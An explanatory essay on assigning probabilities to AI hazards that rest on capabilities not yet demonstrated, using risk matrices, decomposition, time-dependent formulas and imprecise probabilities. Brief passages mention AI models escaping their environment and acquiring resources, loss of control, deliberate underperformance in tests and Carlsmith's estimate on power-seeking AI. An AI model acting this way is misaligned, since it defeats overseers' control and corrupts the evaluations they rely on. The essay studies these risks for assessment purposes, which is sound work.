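# Assigning likelihood to AI hazards that depend on capabilities not yet demonstrated

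## Why there is no frequency to read off

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a product or activity, how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is. Engineers have done it for reactors and aircraft for decades. Companies that train the most capable AI models now do it too, and regulators have begun to expect it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, commits providers that sign the code to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic (large-scale) risk they identify. Some of those harms could occur only through an ability that no model has yet shown.

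Suppose an assessor must rate the risk that a small group causes an epidemic by releasing a pathogen that does not exist in nature, and that the group could design only with an AI model's help. Estimating severity is hard but manageable, because the assessor can work from death tolls in past epidemics. The assessor must also estimate how likely the event is within the next year. No model has managed the design work in tests so far. The assessor has no attacks of this kind to count, and no groups that had such a model but did not use it.

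### Severity, likelihood and the risk matrix

A hazard is a possible source of serious harm, and each hazard discussed here depends on a particular AI capability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the hazard from the harm, which is the bad outcome once it has happened, and treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks. A chain of events leads from hazard to harm. In the pathogen example, someone has to want to use the capability, get access to it and carry out the plan despite whatever defences exist. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, a definition used in both *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, and international product-safety standards.

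A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, and each cell holds an overall rating. The British government's National Risk Register uses one to set pandemics beside cyberattacks. The bands on the likelihood side are likelihood categories. They may be words: the scale in MIL-STD-882E runs from "Frequent" down to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. They may also be numbers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, carry methods from nuclear and aerospace safety over to AI, with bands a factor of ten apart and ratings from 0 to 9. Part of their matrix looks like this:

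| Likelihood over the assessment period | Severe (700+ deaths) | Devastating (40,000+ deaths) | Extreme (3.5 million+ deaths) | Globally catastrophic (500 million+ deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

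Wide bands are attractive because an error of one row, a factor of ten, shifts the rating by at most one level. But an assessor who cannot tell whether the pathogen belongs in the top or bottom row is uncertain by a factor of about ten thousand, which in the "devastating" column is the difference between a 7 and a 4. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical scores are easy to compare but can compress such uncertainty and suggest a precision that nobody has.

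To help people choose a likelihood band, Wisakanto and colleagues attach familiar examples. A person's chance of being struck by lightning in a given year is between one in ten million and one in a million. The chance that a natural pregnancy results in triplets is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. People have counted lightning victims and births, and anyone can calculate the odds for the scale's dice and playing-card examples. But the assessor has to compare these with an event that has never happened. A similar assumption, that a hazard has a frequency, appears in a scoring rule that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes from one AI provider. The rule scores each hazard from 1 to 64. Its short form multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, and its longer form replaces "likelihood" with "frequency".

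### Where likelihoods usually come from

Under MIL-STD-882E, measured rates generally take precedence over verbal descriptions, which assessors use when no rates exist. Even these descriptions presuppose repetition, since "Occasional" describes a mishap likely to occur sometime in the life of one item, or several times across a fleet.

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is from a record of trials, which is useful even if it contains no failures. If a valve has opened correctly in 1,000 independent trials, an engineer can solve (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05 for *p* and report, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. With no trials, the exponent is zero and the left-hand side equals 1 whatever the failure rate, so the record can't rule out any rate. The pathogen row has the same problem because it records zero attacks in zero years during which anyone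 had the capability.

Databases of AI incidents exist, but they have faults. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, describes several, including selective reporting and entries that omit which AI tools were involved. Better reporting would fix both of these but would not help with the pathogen, because an event that requires an ability AI systems lack cannot appear in any database. Ziosi and colleagues note the same lack of relevant history for loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems escape human direction.

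Engineers who have never seen a system fail can still test its parts. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of this approach for a catastrophic failure. Its analysts broke a reactor disaster down into smaller failures, gave each one a probability, and combined the probabilities using diagrams of how one failure leads to another. The method needs a list of the ways the system can fail, and parts whose failure rates someone can measure or model. As Wisakanto and colleagues point out, a power grid has such parts, including generators, lines and transformers. A neural network does not separate into parts like these. Its behaviour can also change with further training, and it may fail in ways that nobody listed.

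The remaining possible source of a frequency is the record of comparable systems. An assessor might hope to use earlier AI models as an insurer uses the accident record of similar cars to price cover for a new one. Suppose ten successive models have failed the pathogen-design test. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a short record, gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the probability of success on the next trial after *s* successes in *n* trials. With no successes in ten trials, the probability is 1 in 12.

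The rule assumes that the trials are interchangeable, so that shuffling their order would lose no information. Successive AI models are far from interchangeable. Developers typically train each new one at greater scale or with more efficient methods, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) observes that models at the frontier of research display new abilities, often ones their developers did not foresee. Applied to a child who has measured under 150 centimetres on ten birthdays in a row, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance of passing 150 by the eleventh, which ignores the child's growth. The next model likewise differs from the last in the property that the assessor is asking about.

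The assessor can also consult experts. Jackson and colleagues consider structured expert judgement a workable source of estimates, with a history in nuclear safety and terrorism studies. They add that experts struggle to give informed answers without earlier data to calibrate on. A panel can produce a number for the pathogen row, but its members would be reasoning from the same limited evidence.

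### Absent, undetected or out of reach

A demonstrated capability is one that a model has shown in a test or in use. When a capability has not been demonstrated, or when no attack has followed, assessors can easily confuse three situations.

The model may lack the capability, meaning that no prompt, tool or extra training within a misuser's means would get it to do the task. The likelihood of the hazard then depends mainly on what developers build next, so an estimate made for the present model goes out of date when a stronger one arrives.

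The capability may instead be present and undetected. What a model does in a test depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts to draw out the most it can do. Someone who tries harder, or tries something else, can reveal an undetected capability without any change to the model. Shevlane and colleagues gave this as one reason to keep testing after release, when users may discover new applications and new ways of prompting. The code of practice also requires providers to leave a safety margin that allows for tests that drew out too little of what the model can do.

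Testers may have found a capability that the people who would misuse it cannot access. The developer may keep the model in-house, open it only to vetted users, or filter its inputs and outputs. The likelihood of misuse would change if the developer released the model more widely, someone stole it, or an equally capable model became available for anyone to download.

A hazard may not have occurred because the AI capability behind it is absent, present but undetected, or present but out of reach. The lack of incidents looks the same in all three cases, but "remote" in the likelihood column would mean something different in each. If the capability is absent, the entry may be right until the next model. If it is present but undetected, the entry may have been wrong when the assessor wrote it. If it is out of reach, the entry is only as reliable as the access controls. None of these cases justifies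 "Eliminated", the lowest likelihood level in MIL-STD-882E, which applies to hazards that engineers have identified and then removed. Under the standard, warnings and training can never move a hazard to that level, and by the same reasoning neither could a rule about who may use a model.

The change that matters for the likelihood column is capability emergence, which means that some AI system *available to the relevant actor* becomes able to do the dangerous task, whether gradually or all at once. A laboratory can therefore have a capability for months before that capability emerges for a terrorist group.

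### Baseline risk and uplift

The likelihood column is also ambiguous until the assessor decides whether it means the total chance of the harm or only the part that AI adds. Baseline risk is the chance of the same harm without the AI capability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first sets this baseline, using attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then measures everything else against it. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the same person using other tools. Uplift contributes to the added risk, as does the number of people who make the attempt.

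Two assessors who agree on every fact could choose different likelihood categories if one rates the total risk and the other rates only AI's contribution. In an invented example, the yearly chance of some attack is 8 in 10,000 without AI and 12 in 10,000 with it. The total falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, while AI's contribution, 4 in 10,000, falls one band lower.

A baseline is also becoming harder to establish. Jackson and colleagues expect data on unassisted attacks to become scarce as attackers use AI in ways that leave no trace, and say researchers may then have to measure uplift by recruiting participants and comparing their performance. The methodology paper's next steps also call for experts to link indicators, such as a model's benchmark scores, to the factors in the risk estimate. For an undemonstrated capability, they would have to start from a score that no model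 has reached.

### Frequency, belief and lack of knowledge

Probability has two common meanings. A frequency is the share of cases in which an event occurs over a long run of similar cases, such as the share of pregnancies that produce triplets. A degree of belief is how confident a particular person is, which might show in the odds at which they would bet, and it can apply to an event that will happen once or never. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out that frequencies cannot express a lack of knowledge. Risk scientists therefore often use degrees of belief, also called subjective probabilities. Any probability in the pathogen row has to be a degree of belief. It must still obey the rules of probability and should change when evidence comes in, but two competent assessors may disagree about the same evidence and have no count of past cases to settle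 the disagreement.

Risk analysts also distinguish aleatory uncertainty, about how a known chance process will turn out, from epistemic uncertainty, about what the process is. Someone may give even odds on heads both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin bent in some unknown way. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads stays at one half for the fair coin but rises to 11 in 12 for the bent one, by Laplace's rule. Touzet and colleagues classify most of the uncertainty about advanced AI as epistemic because the historical data are missing, outsiders have little access to the models, and even developers cannot determine a model's abilities from its internal structure. Chance may play almost no part in whether next year's model will be able to design a pathogen. An assessor who writes "1 in 1,000" could be describing a well-understood process that seldom produces the harm or could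 be guessing, and both estimates go in the same cell of the matrix. Some risk scientists therefore report the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate alongside it.

### Five answers

Assessors who have no frequency to use have five main options. They can estimate the probability that the capability will emerge and the probability that someone would attempt harm with it if it existed and were accessible, then multiply the two. They can give a range of probabilities instead of a single category. They can set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed, without predicting when a model will reach them. They can assume the capability exists and consider what would follow. Or they can decline to give a probability and describe what they know in words.

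These answers differ first over whether anyone can forecast when a capability will arrive. Splitting the estimate depends on such a forecast, whereas a threshold depends on tests that detect the capability in time. The answers also differ over misuse. An assessor who assumes the capability is present needs no forecast but still has to judge what people would do with it. Some hazards involve no misuser. Shevlane and colleagues describe a model that breaks out of its environment, earns money, rents computers and runs further AI systems on them. For such a model, the assessor has to judge propensity, meaning how readily it acts harmfully without being asked to. The case for giving any number depends on how well people did when they put probabilities on earlier technologies that had no precedent.

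## Splitting the estimate: will the capability arrive, and will it be misused?

An assessor who cannot judge the chance of an AI-designed epidemic in one go can judge it in parts. One part is the chance of capability emergence. Another is conditional misuse, the chance that someone uses the capability to attempt harm, given that it exists and they can reach it. What remains is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the three to get the likelihood of a scenario:

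P(harm) = P(capability) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the capability emerges during the assessment period, a 5 percent chance that someone then misuses it, and a 10 percent chance that the attempt causes an epidemic. The product is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

### Different evidence, experts and policies

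The main argument for splitting the estimate is that judging each factor requires different evidence. An assessor can use tests of present models and trends across past ones to judge whether the capability will emerge. To judge how many people want to cause an epidemic, the assessor can study groups that have sought biological weapons.

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry sort the evidence about malicious use in a similar way. A version from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three stages: whether a system can do the harmful task, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in the real world. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind also separates threat modelling from capability evaluation. Its threat modellers work out who might cause severe harm with a powerful model and how, while its capability evaluations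 measure whether a model can do the tasks involved.

Few people are qualified to make the whole estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that experts in both AI and biology may be especially scarce, since the fields have less in common than AI and computer security. If the assessor splits the estimate, machine-learning researchers can judge when the capability might emerge, and specialists in terrorism can judge what people would do with it.

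Different policies also affect different factors. A developer can delay the capability by not training a model that has it. Access controls and screening of DNA orders make misuse less likely, and vaccines and disease surveillance make an attempt less likely to cause an epidemic. An assessor with only the final figure cannot tell which of these measures would reduce it most.

Suppose one assessor gives the capability a 10 percent chance of emerging and a 1 percent chance of leading to harm if it does, while another puts these chances at 1 percent and 10 percent. Both arrive at 1 in 1,000 and choose the same likelihood category. Then a developer releases a model that can design the pathogen. The first assessor's estimate rises to 1 in 100, and the second's to 1 in 10. The assessors had disagreed from the start, but nobody could have known this from their combined estimates alone.

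### Older standards that split likelihood

Risk assessors in other fields already divide likelihood into parts. *Special Publication 800-30*, a 2012 guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to do this for computer-security risks. An organisation rates how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely an attack is to do damage once it has started, then combines the two ratings. *Fixing NIST 800-30*, from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a rival method, gives the example of an attack meant to knock a website offline. The likelihood of downtime depends on how likely such attacks are and on the probability that an attack succeeds.

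ISO 14971, the international standard for medical-device risk, similarly divides the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises, such as a patient touching a live wire, and the probability that the situation then injures someone. When nobody can estimate the probability, the standard has assessors judge the risk by its severity instead.

Neither standard has a separate factor for whether the dangerous ability exists. NIST treats capability as a property of the attacker and weighs it with intent and choice of target. An organisation may drop a type of attack from the assessment if it has identified no adversary able to carry it out. This is sensible when attackers' abilities change slowly, but it would remove the pathogen hazard from the risk matrix until a suitable model appeared.

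NIST recognises that attacks nobody has observed are difficult to rate. For the most sophisticated attackers, it describes approaches ranging from assuming that the attack is certain to happen sometime to assuming that an unobserved attack is unlikely. An assessor who separately estimates whether the capability will emerge can take a position between these extremes and justify it.

### Adding the baseline risk

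The three-factor product covers only harm that someone causes with the AI capability, so the total also has to include the baseline risk. Let *r*₀ be the baseline risk, and let *r*₁ be the chance of the harm, by any route, if the capability exists. Then

P(harm) = P(capability) × *r*₁ + (1 − P(capability)) × *r*₀

AI's contribution is P(capability) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀). In the invented example from the previous section, the yearly chance of an attack was 8 in 10,000 without AI (*r*₀) and 12 in 10,000 with it (*r*₁). If the capability has a 50 percent chance of existing that year, the total chance of an attack is 10 in 10,000, and AI contributes 2 of those 10.

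Adding the baseline directly to the three-factor product can count some attacks twice, because some people who use the AI capability would have attacked anyway. Suppose attacks using the capability make up 5 of the 12 in 10,000, and 1 of those 5 would have happened with other tools. The three-factor product is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in 10,000. Adding the baseline of 8 gives 10.5, which is slightly too high.

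### Adding time

A probability of harm means little without a time period. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors fix a time frame at the start and consider how many opportunities for each step will arise within it. For a capability that does not exist yet, that number depends on when the capability arrives, because an earlier arrival leaves more time for someone to misuse it.

Suppose an assessor is interested in the next three years. The capability has a 10 percent chance of arriving at the start of year 1 and a 20 percent chance at the start of each of years 2 and 3. Once it arrives, the chance of a successful attack is 1 percent a year.

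| Arrival | Chance of arrival then | Years of exposure | Chance of an attack by the end of year 3 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 10% | 3 | 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% | 0.30% |
| Start of year 2 | 20% | 2 | 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% | 0.40% |
| Start of year 3 | 20% | 1 | 1.00% | 0.20% |
| Later or never | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The total is about 0.9 percent. More generally, if *f*(*t*) is the chance that the capability arrives at the start of year *t* and *h* is the yearly attack risk afterwards, the chance of harm within *N* years is

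P(harm within *N* years) = Σ *f*(*t*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^(*N* − *t* + 1)]

where the sum runs over years 1 to *N*. The baseline risk comes on top, as before.

Ignoring the arrival dates gives a different answer. The capability has a 50 percent chance of arriving within the three years. Multiplying this by one year's attack risk gives 0.5 percent, which is too low because an early arrival leaves more than one year of exposure. Multiplying it by three years' risk gives about 1.5 percent, which is too high because the capability probably won't exist from the start.

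The time-dependent form is also useful for comparing policies. Delaying every arrival date in the example by a year cuts the three-year risk from 0.9 to 0.4 percent, while halving the yearly attack risk cuts it only to about 0.45 percent. Over ten years, with no further chance of arrival after year 3, halving the attack risk is more effective. It still removes roughly half the risk, while the one-year delay removes only about a ninth of the expected exposure.

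A constant yearly risk is a simplification. Would-be attackers may need time to learn what a model can do, and defenders may later catch up. If the attack risk were zero in the first year after arrival, 1 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third, the total would be about 0.5 percent instead of 0.9. To handle a changing risk, analysts add up the hazard rate over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the sum is *H*, the probability of the event is 1 − e^(−*H*). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, for a probability of about 11 percent.

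Some dangers do not build up with time in this way. Gan, who models loss of control over AI, distinguishes the hazard from models in use at a given capability from the hazard of advancing to a stronger model. Slower development prolongs exposure to the models in use but does not change the hazard of each advance. Misuse is mostly a hazard from models in use, since people need time with a model to misuse it.

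### When the factors move together

Multiplying separate estimates of whether a capability will arrive and whether it will be successfully misused can produce a large error if the same conditions affect both. Suppose an assessor gives a 30 percent chance that AI progress over the next few years will be fast and a 70 percent chance that it will be slow.

| | Chance of this world | Chance the capability arrives | Chance of misuse if it arrives | Chance of both |
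|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 30% | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Slow world | 70% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Weighting the last column by the chance of each world gives 0.3 × 1.6% + 0.7 × 0.02% = 0.49 percent, the correct figure. If one team instead estimates the chance of arrival averaged over the two worlds, it gets 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31 percent. If another team does the same for the chance of misuse, it gets 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 0.74 percent. Multiplying these averages gives 0.23 percent, less than half the correct figure.

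The product formula is correct, but it requires the chance of misuse *given* that the capability has arrived, and 0.74 percent is not that number. If the capability arrives, there is a 77 percent chance (0.24/0.31) that the world is a fast one. The chance of misuse given arrival is therefore about 1.6 percent, and multiplying it by the 31 percent chance of arrival gives 0.49 percent.

Misuse could be more likely in a fast world because developers would have less time to build safeguards, and because several companies might reach the capability within months of each other, including some that let anyone download their models. Misuse could also be less likely in a fast world, for example if fast progress alarmed governments into restricting access. If the two misuse rates were swapped, the true figure would be 0.19 percent, but multiplying the averages would give 0.45 percent.

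Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. It also occurs within the misuse estimate, where the number of attempts may rise with the chance of success because more people will try an attack they expect to work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges leaving this relationship out.

Errors in testing can also affect many estimates at once. If evaluators elicit a model's capabilities poorly, or the model deliberately underperforms in tests, every estimate that relies on the results will be too low. According to the *Methodology*, uncertainty about this would outweigh every other parameter in a set of risk models.

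An assessor can avoid the worst of the problem by describing a few possible worlds and estimating both factors in each, as in the table. The misuse specialists then need to know how quickly the capability arrived, who has it and what defences are in place, not just that it exists.

### Carlsmith's chain for power-seeking AI

The best-known estimate of this kind concerns a hazard that can arise without anyone misusing AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates the chance that certain AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The estimate covers systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or hacking, and that could make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six premises, assuming that any earlier premises are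 true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
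| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The first premise is that the capability will arrive by 2070. If that were certain, the product of the probabilities would rise only to about 8 percent, so most of Carlsmith's doubt concerns what happens after the capability arrives. The arrival date still affects the later premises, because systems that arrived in 2030 would have 40 years to cause a catastrophe before the 2070 deadline, while systems that arrived in 2068 would have two. Anyone estimating those premises has to average over the possible arrival dates, which the time-dependent form would set out year by year.

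### Estimating harm at each level of capability

The methodology published by the research organisation SaferAI in 2025 estimates how much harm would follow at each level of capability, but not when that capability will arrive. SaferAI has tested it mainly on cyberattacks. For each type of attack, the risk depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

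To link these numbers to AI, SaferAI takes a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and ranks the tasks by difficulty. Experts then imagine a model that solves a particular task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but usually fails at harder ones. For example, they might estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to this model could write a certain kind of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values between them to produce a curve from benchmark score to risk. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, similarly starts its model of AI-assisted bioterrorism from a hypothetical test result.

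Combined with a forecast of capabilities, such a curve gives a more general version of the product formula:

P(harm) = Σ P(the best available model is at level *ℓ*) × P(harm | level *ℓ*)

This removes the sharp distinction between absent and present capabilities. A model that cannot design a whole pathogen might still help with part of the work, and the three-factor formula does not account for that help.

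The evidence is weakest for capability levels that no model has reached. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare participants working with and without a model and so cannot be run on a model that does not exist. The *Methodology* also acknowledges that their results apply only to the model tested and soon go out of date. SaferAI uses benchmarks instead because they are cheap and apply to many models, including hypothetical ones, but experts still have to guess how a high score would translate into successful attacks.

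Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The best AI systems at the time already increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and the estimates were significantly higher for a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios. Their estimates of uplift varied more as the tasks became harder, and they disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

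### Long chains

A common criticism of decomposition is that long chains push the estimate down. Six steps at 50 percent each multiply to less than 2 percent, even if nobody had a strong reason to doubt any single step. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples comes from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2 percent chance, but he won the nomination.

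The multiplication was valid, but each probability should have assumed that the earlier stages had happened. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than people thought at the start, so the probability of surviving the sixth should be well above even. People tend to judge each step from what they know today, without imagining what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. They are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 percent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raised this objection to Carlsmith's report. His own probabilities for the same six premises multiply to more than 77 percent.

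Small errors in the same direction also accumulate, which favours short chains. Someone who understates every factor by a fifth will get about a quarter of the correct answer with six factors, but about half of it with three. SaferAI's rules for building a scenario also help prevent this, because they have analysts leave out steps that an attacker could do without and steps that could fail only for a reason already counted. In the pathogen example, "recruits a trained virologist" should not be a step if the AI model would make the virologist unnecessary.

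### Unpacked scenarios and missing routes

Describing a scenario in more detail can also push an estimate up. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more probable. In one of their experiments, people estimated on average that natural causes accounted for 58 percent of deaths. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. An assessor who lists a doomsday sect, a lone scientist and a state-backed group may likewise estimate a higher chance of misuse than one who considers misuse as a whole.

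Listing alternatives and adding up their probabilities biases an estimate in the opposite direction to multiplying steps, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. Assessors can check for the bias from listing alternatives by describing in equal detail the ways that nothing happens, such as a group losing interest, failing in the laboratory or getting caught.

Multiplication does prevent one error that vivid scenarios cause. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union during 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination cannot be more likely than the break alone, but the average estimate for it was more than three times as high. Multiplying the chance of an invasion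 by the chance of a break given an invasion cannot produce a result larger than either number.

Splitting the estimate does not account for routes to harm that nobody thought of. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed how easily people overlook possibilities missing from a list. They gave participants a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version with several major branches missing. The share they assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8 percent to 47 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent, and experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

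Analysts usually account for routes outside the model by adding a "leak" term, an extra probability of harm. If two known routes have independent chances of 1 and 2 percent, the chance that at least one leads to harm is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3 percent. A leak of 1 percent raises this to about 4 percent. SaferAI describes the leak term but sets it to zero for simplicity, so its totals cover only the routes in the model. Any other value is hard to choose because analysts have little evidence about routes that nobody has listed.

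### Does splitting improve human estimates?

Psychologists have tested decomposition on questions with known answers. In 1975, J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon divided 151 people into two groups. One estimated quantities directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in a year, and the other estimated the components of each quantity. Decomposition gave better answers, especially on subjects people knew little about.

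Later work found that the benefit of decomposition depends on the question. In a 1994 study, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people. Decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but it often made answers to other questions worse. When Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin asked people for whole probability distributions in 1993, decomposition improved neither accuracy nor how well people's confidence matched their results. But Don Kleinmuntz and colleagues found in 1996 that judgements improved when people estimated conditional probabilities and the researchers combined them mathematically.

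In a small check, SaferAI deliberately falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline cyberattack model, along with the reasons for them, and sent the model to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can recognise a bad estimate for a single step, at least in a field with plenty of data on past attacks. However, the check involved only one reviewer, and the attacks in the model did not use AI.

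Splitting the estimate can also make experts appear to agree more than they do. They may accept similar values for every factor but disagree about the total, because they disagree about how the factors combine, which the analyst who built the model decided for them. Asking the experts to also estimate the total directly would reveal this disagreement.

The pathogen estimate is extreme and highly uncertain, like the questions on which decomposition helped most. But decomposition worked on those questions because people knew more about the parts than about the whole. Someone who has no idea how much film Americans buy may have a fair idea of how many households there are and how many own a camera. In the case of AI misuse, people may have a fair idea of how many groups want to cause an epidemic. It is less clear that anyone knows when a model will be able to design the pathogen, and a tenfold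 error in that estimate makes the product wrong by the same factor.

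## Giving a range instead of one category

In the three-year example, the total risk came to 0.9 percent because the assessor put the yearly chance of an attack, once the capability exists, at exactly 1 percent. The assessor would find it hard to defend that figure against someone who preferred 0.5 or 2 percent. If the assessor commits only to a value between 0.1 and 5 percent and keeps the same arrival dates, the total could be from about 0.09 percent to 4.4 percent. That range spans three likelihood bands in the matrix that Wisakanto and colleagues propose. For a disaster with at least 40,000 deaths, the overall rating could be 5, 6 or 7.

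Some statisticians and philosophers think the assessor should report the whole range, because choosing a single number or matrix cell implies more knowledge than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of global temperatures rising by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who puts the probability at 0.75 would struggle to explain why it is not 0.7497.

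### Lower and upper probabilities

An imprecise probability represents a belief as a set or interval of probabilities instead of one number. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the field its name, explained the two ends of the interval through betting. If a ticket pays $100 when an attack happens within three years, a person's lower probability corresponds to the highest price they would pay for it, and their upper probability to the lowest price at which they would sell it. With a range of 0.09 to 4.4 percent, the assessor would buy at 9 cents or less, sell at $4.40 or more, and do neither in between. An assessor with a single probability of 0.9 percent would have to be willing to buy at any price below 90 cents and sell at any price above it.

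A more general version uses a set of probability distributions. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that fits the evidence. In the three-year example, the committee has one member for every attack risk between 0.1 and 5 percent. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by the ordinary rules of probability.

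A set of probability distributions contains more information than the intervals derived from it. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. In every distribution in the set, these two probabilities add up to 2/3, but the separate intervals do not show this.

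The economist Daniel Ellsberg used this kind of urn in 1961 to question whether people's beliefs fit single probabilities. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they consider blue less likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they consider blue more likely. No single probability for blue is consistent with both preferences. Someone who gives blue a range of probabilities and dislikes unknown odds can hold both without contradiction.

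Unlike an imprecise probability, a credible interval comes from a single probability distribution. It describes an uncertain quantity, such as a death toll or a rate. An assessor might be 90 percent sure that the yearly attack risk lies between 0.1 and 5 percent, and can average over the distribution for that risk to get one probability of harm. For instance, if attack risks of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent receive equal weight, the three-year total is about 1.8 percent. An assessor with an imprecise probability has no such weights and so does not average.

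The assessor could choose weights, but the choice would affect the result. Weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent reduce the total to about 0.8 percent, which is one band lower, and the assessor has no evidence that favours either set of weights.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that people who use them can still distinguish good evidence from poor, because a probability based on good evidence would move less in response to new evidence, as with the fair coin and the bent one. This is correct, but the likelihood column of a risk matrix records only the current probability, not how easily it would change.

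### How risk matrices misrank hazards

Assessors use risk matrices largely to decide which hazards deserve attention first. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that matrices rank hazards poorly even when the underlying numbers are known. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to hazards of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

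The matrix from Wisakanto and colleagues allows such errors. A 1 in 50 chance of 1,000 deaths (20 expected deaths) gets a 6, while a 1 in 1,250 chance of 3 million deaths (2,400 expected deaths) gets a 5.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the cause is geometric. If risk is probability times severity, a line joining hazards of equal risk slopes downwards across the grid, since a more severe hazard must be less probable to carry the same risk. The borders between cells run only horizontally and vertically, so they cannot follow such a line. Cox proved that a matrix can at least ensure that every hazard in its highest category carries more risk than any in its lowest, provided that no cell in one category shares an edge with a cell in the other. This requires at least three categories, and hazards in neighbouring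 categories can still be ranked wrongly.

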